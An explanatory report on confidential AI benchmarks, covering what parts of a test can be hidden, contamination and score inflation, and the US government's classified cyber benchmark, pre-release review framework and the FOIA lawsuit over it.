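# Confidential benchmarks for evaluating AI models: whether they are needed and what precedent they set

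## What is a confidential benchmark, and what about it can be kept secret?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare AI models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT) or to check whether a model has reached a threshold, meaning a score or finding that changes how they treat it, for example by prompting a review before release. A confidential benchmark is one that its holder keeps at least partly secret from the public. The secret part may be only the answer key, or it may be nearly everything, including the score.

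Developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the internet, which can include tests posted on public websites. A model trained on the test questions scores higher than its abilities warrant. Evaluators call this contamination, and it is the usual reason for keeping a test secret. Tests can also be kept secret for security reasons. Some questions in biology or computer security could help an attacker, and in June 2026 the United States government ordered a classified benchmark, one under national-security secrecy rules, to decide which models its agencies should see before release.

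### From question to decision

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems, and writes 200 tasks. In each task the model gets a connection to a small simulated network with a planted weakness, and somewhere inside is a secret string of characters that only a successful intruder can read. The model's output is a series of commands followed by an answer. A grading program compares the answer with the key and records a 1 or a 0. The evaluator adds up the ones, divides by 200 and compares the result with a pass mark of 60%, or 120 tasks. A model that reaches the mark goes to a government reviewer before release, and a model below it does not. (In a test of dangerous abilities, "passing" is the unwelcome outcome for the developer, the reverse of a school exam.)

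Few of those steps are automatic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls the whole set of choices the "evaluation protocol": which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. Some of these choices can change the score a lot. For example, if the developer's safeguards stay on, the model may refuse tasks it could have solved. Where no simple answer key exists, evaluators often have a second language model grade the output against a rubric, and the guidance advises them to check a sample of those grades against human judgement.

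The evaluator then has to combine the marks into one score. Suppose the model always solves 100 of the 200 tasks, never solves 40, and solves each of the remaining 60 half of the time. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 130, a score of 65%. If the evaluator gives the same model three attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the chance that each uncertain task counts as solved rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the score rises to about 76%. If all three attempts must work, that chance drops to 12.5% and the score to about 54%, which is below the pass mark.

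This happens with real tests too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks at how OpenAI reported its o3 model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory protocols. When OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer from a list, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers at SecureBio later ran both models in the harder format they recommend, where the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's format hadn't shown.

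Even with the rule settled, 130 out of 200 is an estimate. If we treat the 200 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 58% to 72%, which includes the pass mark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used the scores of 22 models on three common benchmarks to show how evaluators can often measure this uncertainty more precisely.

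### Content, design, threshold and results

The holder of a benchmark can keep some parts of it secret and publish others, so "secret test" is too coarse a description. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method of combining the marks into a score. Design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. In the invented test, the simulated networks and secret strings are content. The claim that the test measures an ability to break into ordinary company networks is design, and so is any evidence for that claim, such as a finding that professional security testers do much better on the tasks than students.

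For the SAT, the American college admission exam, the College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict later college grades. Truong and colleagues want AI benchmarks to follow that pattern, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar proposal.

The scoring rule is hard to place in this division. Truong and colleagues define it as content, which they would hide, but elsewhere in the same paper they call for public scoring methods. Their case for hiding it draws on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site ranks models with a publicly known formula, and they argue that developers can tune a model to that formula without making it better in general. But the invented model scores 54%, 65% or 76% depending on the rule, and a reader who does not know the rule cannot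 interpret any of those numbers. So it makes sense to consider secrecy separately for the questions and the scoring rule, even if both count as content.

Questions can also be secret to different degrees. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels for a registry of benchmarks, ranging from fully public to closed data that the owner typically does not share. Between these are public questions without the answers, and private data that academic researchers can obtain. Tests whose questions keep changing have a separate label.

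The threshold for passing can also be kept secret. Truong and colleagues mention thresholds along with questions among the things to hide, but a threshold belongs to the decision more than to the test, since an agency could move the pass mark from 60% to 70% without changing any tasks. They also point out that a hidden threshold differs from an undecided one. A developer can try to guess a mark that the evaluator has fixed but not disclosed, but there is no number to guess if the evaluator hasn't chosen one. The difference also matters to the public, because an evaluator who has not committed to a mark can pick one after seeing the score.

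The results can also be kept secret, even when the test is open. They include the overall score, the breakdown by type of task, the margin of error and the decision that follows. Truong and colleagues cite press reports that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest, so the other 26 scores stayed hidden even though anyone could see how the ranking worked.

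### Who hides tests, and for what reasons

A developer can keep a private benchmark for testing its own models. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues found that the description gave too little detail for a reader to tell whether the questions tested factual recall or reasoning and planning. They suggest publishing one example question, with the dangerous details blacked out if necessary.

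Outside evaluators also keep tests confidential. Scale AI, which produces training data and evaluates models, bases its SEAL rankings of models on unpublished questions. Governments have done the same for longer. NIST has tested face-recognition software on data that vendors do not see, and has since opened a wider programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers submit models for testing on unreleased data (NIST, 2026).

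Confidential tests differ in whom they are hidden from. A developer's private test is hidden from the public and competitors but not from the developer, so outsiders have only the company's word that it did not train on the questions. An outside evaluator hides the questions from the developer, at least at first. But as Truong and colleagues note, an evaluator who tests a commercial model through the company's online interface has to send each question in full, and the company may log it.

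The wish for accurate scores is a good reason to hide a benchmark's questions and answers, and possibly its scoring rule, but a weaker reason to hide its design. A developer who knows what a test measures might learn which skills to train, but not the answers. Another reason for secrecy is the information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. This applies to particular questions and answers, and sometimes to results, since attackers could learn from a detailed finding that a model is good at one step of an attack. Commercial and state interests can be reasons to hide much more. A company may not want to give away questions that it paid experts to write, and a government may not want a rival to learn which abilities worry it, or at what level. A benchmark's holder can have all of these motives at once, so a good reason for hiding one part of a test is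 not necessarily a reason for hiding the rest. Secrecy can also serve other purposes. The medical version of HELM, an otherwise open Stanford benchmark, withholds certain items to protect patients.

The table compares five tests by what the public can see. HELM publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and its scoring scripts, and documents 42 scenarios and 7 metrics. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by François Chollet and colleagues, represents the mixed type that *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes. This type has one public question set and another held in reserve, and developers can ask for a model to be tested on the reserved set. The US classified benchmark is the one the president ordered in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

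| Test | Holder | Questions and answers | Design | Threshold | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Stanford University | Public, except some medical items | Public | None | Public |
| ARC-AGI | ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit | One set public, another in reserve | Public | None | Public |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Hidden | Broad task categories public, specifics hidden | Hidden | Public rankings |
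| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | Hidden | Tasks and metrics public | None | Public, with margins of error |
| US classified benchmark | National Security Agency and other agencies | Classified | Only the subject is public: advanced cyber capabilities | Classified | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The SEAL row follows Truong and colleagues' comparison, though in their fuller discussion they give Scale more credit for explaining its methods. The classified threshold row follows the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The two government tests date from within two months of each other but share almost nothing except hidden questions, so you can't tell much about what the public will get to see just from knowing that a government holds a test.

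### Benchmarks and uplift studies

Benchmarks are only one way to find out whether a model is dangerous, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated tests cannot meet every objective. Much of the public debate about biological and cyber risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as internet search. Whereas a benchmark tests the model itself, an uplift study is an experiment that compares how people perform with and without access to the model.

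For the invented case, an uplift study might recruit 100 people with little hacking experience and have them all try to break into the same simulated network. Fifty get the model and an internet connection, and the other fifty get only the internet connection. If 20 people succeed with the model and 12 without it, the success rates are 40% and 24%, so the uplift is 16 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the model's own score of 65%, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might solve hard tasks alone but be of little use to a beginner who can't describe what he wants, or it might score badly alone but help a lot by explaining error messages to someone who is stuck.

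People in the field do not always distinguish the terms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with a NIST centre and keeps private so that models cannot learn them. Scale's research lead said the aim was partly to find out how much uplift a novice can get. But the figures Scale reported are for models. It tested roughly 30, and the best correctly answered about 67% of the dual-use questions (those with both harmless and harmful applications). DualChem is therefore a benchmark, and drawing a conclusion about novices from its scores requires a further argument or an experiment with actual novices.

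### What an outsider can still check

Go back to the 200 cyber tasks, and suppose that the model solves 130 of them and that the evaluator sends it for review.

If the evaluator hides only the tasks and the answer key, outsiders can still check much of the benchmark. Under the published rule of one attempt per task, they can confirm that 130 successes on 200 tasks make 65%, and work out from the margin of error that the model's true score might be below the 60% threshold. A security expert can read the design and object that a network with one planted weakness and no defenders is much easier to break into than a bank's. If the evaluator also reports how professional testers did on the same tasks, critics can argue about whether the threshold is sensible. Another laboratory can write 200 new tasks to the same description and see whether the models rank in the same order. But outsiders must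 rely on the evaluator, or on an inspector with access, to find a wrong answer key or notice that thirty tasks are close copies of a puzzle on a public website.

Suppose the evaluator now hides the design too. The public learns that a model scored 65% on "a cyber test" with a pass mark of 60%. People can still see that the model passed and can rank it against other models that took the test. But nobody outside can tell whether 65% reflects the skill of a keen student or a professional intruder, so they have no basis for worry or reassurance.

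A pass mark is hard to keep secret from anyone who can see both the scores and the decisions. If the evaluator reviews a model that scored 65% and lets through one that scored 58%, the pass mark is probably between the two, assuming it did not change in the meantime. A decision on a model that scored 61% would narrow the range further, and after enough models an observer would have a fairly good idea of the number. An evaluator who wants to hide the pass mark therefore has a reason to hide the scores or the decisions too, even if publishing them would otherwise be harmless.

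If the evaluator keeps the scores secret, outsiders have only its decisions to work with. They can compare these with public cyber benchmarks and ask why the evaluator reviewed one model but not another that does better on all of them. The mismatch could be a mistake, or the secret test could measure something the public ones miss, and outsiders cannot tell which. If the evaluator keeps its decisions secret too, outsiders can check only procedural facts, such as which office runs the test and whether it was ready by the deadline.

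## What has the United States government classified?

Most of what the public knows about the American classified benchmark is procedural, and it comes mainly from one page of an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. Section 3 covers testing AI models before release.

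### The text of the order

Section 3 gave the secretaries of the Treasury, war and homeland security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to create a voluntary framework under which developers could bring unreleased models to the government. The secretary of war was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and the secretary of homeland security through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks.

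The order defines a covered frontier model only by the threshold. Because the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered. The label is not purely a warning, since Section 2 requires the Department of Homeland Security to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

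The director of the NSA has the deciding role, but it isn't quite clear what the director decides. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" comes straight after the passage on the threshold and is followed by a list of officials to consult. The nearest determination in the text is that of the threshold, so the director probably sets the threshold. But the sentence could also mean that the director rules on each model. In the invented test of 200 tasks, the director would set the threshold at 60% under the first reading, and a model's score would determine whether it met the threshold. Under the second, the director would see a score of 65% and then rule on the model. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter to two White House officials, read the passage as letting the director decide about sharing.

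It is also unclear how much the word "classified" covers. The order applies it to the benchmarking process. If setting the threshold is part of that process, the threshold is classified as well, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported it that way. The order's sentence could also be read as two separate instructions, to build a classified process and to set a threshold. The government seems to follow the first reading, or at least it has not published a threshold.

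The agencies are to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define what is appropriate, and this provision does not mention the public or Congress. Because it mentions only the assessments, a developer could learn how its model performed without learning the threshold it had to meet.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. So a developer that wants its partners to have a model on 31 March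 could give it to the government on 1 March, and the public would get it later, on a date the order doesn't set.

Section 3 ends by barring its use to authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can therefore formally skip the procedure, but ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend two models. Developers that take part cannot rely on the order in court because, under a closing clause, it creates no enforceable right.

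### The framework that officials would not publish

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The statement, as Axios quoted it, did not cover the benchmark, which had the same deadline. The public has no confirmation that the NSA finished the benchmark or settled on a threshold by 1 August.

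The order describes only the benchmarking as "classified", and the official did not claim that the framework was classified. The official told Axios that some things may be unclassified, but that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". This explains why the White House thought it could withhold the document, but not why it wanted to. Semafor asked for the reasons and got no reply. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports a White House argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to keep the benchmark secret, but it doesn't obviously extend to the rules on how a company books a review. On this point, the order contains only the general remark that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

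Outsiders know about the framework from people who saw it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials presented the result to a larger group. That group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, Axios later reported in *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so the companies were working largely from memory.

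Their accounts agree on the outline. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meetings describe a 30-day review in which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They want to review models that are as close to launch as possible. The framework excludes open models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A day after the Axios report, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

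The framework reportedly describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that the document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the order, however, a covered model is one that reaches the NSA's threshold. The loose wording may be meant to tell a company when to come forward, with the classified test then deciding whether its model is covered. Or the NSA may have had no threshold in August, and the wording was a substitute for one. Five weeks later, companies were still asking how to define a covered model. "The definition is basically the government saying to industry 'you know'", one source told Axios. Even the companies involved in the discussions could not tell whether the threshold was secret or had not been decided.

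### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software weaknesses that the administration had set up under another section of the order.

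Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the classified benchmarks and thresholds "are not the subject of these requests", so no ruling in the case will make them public.

The National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The science office said the same day that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not acknowledged the request by the end of the month.

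Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of that month. It argued that the request was urgent because new models were already going through a review whose rules outsiders could not see.

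By mid-September the science office had produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. He could tell little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussion. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the records of legal authority, and the documents naming the trusted partners and the terms that AI companies had received for GOLD EAGLE.

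The main answer came on 30 October, when the National Cyber Director's office sent a letter on behalf of all four agencies refusing to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the parties in September. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which goes through the letter and the attached index. In these lawsuits, an agency's index lists each document it is withholding, with a short description and a legal ground. This index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, and the office maintained that it could not separate out any part for release.

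| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information properly classified for national defence or foreign policy reasons. Exemption 3 applies secrecy rules from other laws, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) explains. Here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, presidential communications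 and lawyers' advice.

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August, which was that the framework was unclassified but the administration preferred not to publicize it. By the end of October the government was arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or they may think that some passages, perhaps those that touch on the benchmark, were classified all along. If the document was already classified on 4 August, everyone who saw it at the company briefing should have held a security clearance. Most coverage in August assumed that the benchmark was classified and the framework was not, and the claim makes that less certain.

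The index also shows that the 28 messages told AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model, and that the first dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the deadline for the threshold. Officials were therefore approving partners for at least one model they called covered when the NSA may not have had a finished test. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so it seems to choose partners from the developers' own customers. The record it cited for its legal authority is a draft executive order written nine days before Trump signed the final one. The government withheld that draft, and Protect Democracy's complaint that no official would name a statute behind the framework remains unresolved.

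Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the case documents it had reviewed by 6 November. An exemption claimed on an index is only the government's position, and a judge can reject it.

### The testing centre that stopped publishing

Before the order, the government had an office that tested AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Because it is a civilian body, it could share findings with the public and other researchers.

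In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop while agencies put the order into effect. The centre would go on testing models internally, according to the article, which the Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources were unnamed, and some of them saw a contest over who controls model testing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded by calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praising Cairncross, but the Journal quoted no denial from her.

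Later evidence supports the report. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about it. On 13 August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had recently stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese AI models. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). PBS News' version of the Associated Press story, *AP sources* (2026), adds that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The deadline for the benchmark and the framework had passed three months earlier.

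The centre had earlier published assessments of what particular models could do and how they compared, including the work on Chinese models that Khanna missed. NIST also lists guidance for evaluators among its output, such as a paper on the statistics of test scores. But the public never saw all the centre's testing, so the openness that ended in June was only partial. By May 2026 the centre had completed, though not necessarily published, more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to the Commerce Department's count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

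There were signs of a change before the order. On 5 May the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre their models before release. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that six days later Reuters found the announcement had been removed from the department's website. The Journal's sources attributed the removal to White House officials. The order gave the centre no role by name. It requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but assigns the testing itself to other bodies.

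The government has stopped publishing its own account of how the leading models perform, but NIST still promises public results from its separate programme for testing AI on unreleased data. Scale AI also published model scores on DualChem, the chemistry test it built with the centre, after the centre's latest change of name.

By early November 2026 the public position was this:

| What the public knows | What the public does not know |
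|---|---|
| The classified benchmark tests advanced cyber capabilities | Its tasks, its scoring rule and any evidence that it measures real attacking ability |
| Agencies had until 1 August to build it | Whether they finished it |
| The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting other officials | The threshold, and whether the director also rules on each model |
| Developers and researchers can receive assessments "as appropriate" | Who has received any, and what the scores were |
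| The framework is voluntary and fills seven pages | Its text, and what officials check during the 30 days |
| People briefed on it say that it covers only closed models | How it defines "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" |
| Officials approved trusted partners for early access from 25 June onwards | The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them |
| Large developers saw the framework on 4 August | Which of them have agreed to its terms |
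| The government claims four FOIA exemptions for the 30 records | Whether a court will accept them |
| The Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research | What it has found since June, and when it will publish again |

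## Does hiding a test keep its scores accurate?

Most private benchmarks are kept private because their holders expect a public test to give inflated scores, not for national security reasons. Public tests do inflate scores for some models and some tests, but where the inflation has been measured best it is modest, and several leading models have shown almost none. Hidden questions also become less useful over time, and hiding them doesn't stop developers from running many versions of a model and reporting only the best score.

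### How a public test loses value

The simplest way for scores to become inaccurate is contamination, in which test material is copied into a model's training data. This can happen even if the original test page never enters that data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list other sources, including blog posts, teaching materials, written-up solutions and the question-and-answer collections that developers use for further training. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. These questions are therefore easy to find, but that doesn't prove that any particular developer trained on them.

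Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, commonly by deleting passages that share long runs of words with a known test. This misses paraphrases. Suppose a test question is how many eggs 12 hens lay in three weeks if each lays five a week, and a tutoring site has the same problem about ducks, worded differently. The two share no long run of words, so the tutoring page isn't deleted, and a model trained on it has in effect been trained on the test question. Some developers also compare passages by meaning, which catches more paraphrases, but then they have to decide whether a passage is a copy or just a similar exercise.

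A developer can also tune a model toward a test without copying anything. It can commission practice problems in the same style, or save dozens of versions of the model during training and release whichever does best on the test. These are ordinary engineering practices that few people would call cheating, but they can raise the score more than they improve the model's ability.

Even new questions can overstate a model's ability if they belong to a familiar type. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on encoding and decoding English words with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model got 82% right with a shift of three, the most common version online, but 40% with a shift of six and 34% with a shift of nine, although the method is the same.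 An evaluator who wrote new messages with a shift of three and kept them secret would still have overestimated the model's ability to use the cipher.

### How large the gaps are

Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones. This raises the suspicion that GPT-4 had memorized the older problems, but twenty problems are too few to measure how much memory adds to a score.

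Zhang, Da and colleagues made the comparison on a proper scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write GSM1k, without help from any language model, as a private counterpart to GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A second person solved each of the 2,108 draft problems without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed. After a further audit, they dropped more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

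The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team checked this. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8k appeared, did about equally well on both sets.

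Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, which matched the old ones in difficulty. The Phi and Mistral model families showed a drop at almost every size. The most advanced models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new set. Models whose accuracy dropped could still be capable. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

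The strongest models may show no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models had seen the old problems but could solve them without remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, the result may not carry over to harder tests. A model that finds school arithmetic easy gains nothing from remembering the answers, but it might gain a lot on problems at the edge of its ability.

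Copying also explained only part of the gap. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, but the link was loose (the paper reports 0.36, in one place as the rank correlation and in another as its square). One of the models with the largest gaps was not especially likely to reproduce the questions. Its training had rewarded correct solution steps, and the researchers suspect that this taught it the right reasoning for GSM8k without showing it the questions.

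For newer models, the most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, the model gets a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It writes its own fix, which passes if it satisfies a set of automatic checks. The model doesn't see the checks, so in a sense the answer key is hidden, but the human programmers' original fixes are public.

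OpenAI tested what models remembered by having its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the task description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI was testing competitors' models as well as its own, but it published examples beside the original fixes, so readers can compare them. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered.

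The size of the effect on scores is also unclear. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter whose name the bug report never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning drew on the project's release notes. On a 500-task test, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score. That is only a rough indication of the inflation, because a model can sometimes guess a conventional name, and memory may also help with solvable tasks.

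The tasks were almost impossible because the checks were faulty. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they tested for features that the task description left out. The audit covered only these difficult tasks, so the rate for the whole test is probably much lower. Still, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

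Contamination raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, while bad checks lowered them. Keeping the tasks secret from the start could have prevented the contamination but would not have fixed the checks. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI told developers to use a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited for errors too. OpenAI reports that the leading models' scores on that test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. We can't tell from the public scores whether a rise that fast reflects real progress or tuning toward the test.

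Reddy and Karmakar reworded public questions, which takes less work than writing new ones. For each of 100 MMLU questions, they had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and an indirect variant that described the question's subject without naming it. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect variants. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each fell 14.6 points on the indirect variants, while GPT-4o's score did not fall.

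I wouldn't put much weight on those numbers.

GPT-4o wrote the variants, and its own score rose by nine points on the paraphrases, so the rewording may have favored it. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, which suggests a fault in how its answers were read. The paper gives the average drop on the indirect variants as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another.

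Gaps of this size matter more for some uses than others. An eight-point error would change the order of a leaderboard where neighbouring models are one point apart, but a model that scores 90% on a test with a pass mark of 60% would still pass.

### What secrecy does to a developer's incentives

Truong and colleagues also make an economic argument for hiding a test. They treat evaluation as a game in which the evaluator sets the test and the developer then decides where to focus its effort. The developer wants a high score because that brings customers and investment. If it knows the exact questions and scoring rule, the easiest way to get a high score may be to work only on those.

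An economic model by Braverman and Garg concerns people who alter their details to satisfy an automated decision system. In their model, the best balance between accurate decisions and effort wasted on manipulation requires some randomness in the decisions. A test that draws different hidden questions for each run has this randomness, because a developer who submits the same AI model twice can get two different scores.

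Another model, by Ederer and colleagues, examines hiding how much each part of a test counts. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort, each of which adds one point to its score in either coding or mathematics. If the developer knows that coding counts for 80% of the overall score and mathematics for 20%, it puts everything into coding and raises its overall score by 8 points. Now suppose the developer knows only that a coin toss will decide which subject counts for 80% and which for 20%. Putting all ten units into coding then raises the overall score by either 8 points or 2, while splitting them equally always raises it by 5. The average gain is 5 in both cases, so only a developer that dislikes risk has a reason to split its effort.

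Ederer and colleagues find that this kind of secrecy can work better than the best open scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. AI companies may not dislike risk, however. If first place on a leaderboard brings most of the publicity, a company might prefer to gamble on one subject.

The argument also assumes that developers respond to a test by gaming it. If they respond by improving the model, an open test has advantages. A developer who learns that its model fails at long calculations can fix that, whereas one who learns only that the model scored 54% knows little about what to fix. Truong and colleagues also point out that developers who pool their scores can work out more about a fixed hidden test than one working alone, which is unfair to developers outside the group. They add that if the evaluator doesn't know what developers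 believe about a hidden test, it can misjudge how they will respond, and the results may be less accurate than those of an open test.

The possibility of real improvement is a further reason to publish what a test measures while hiding its questions.

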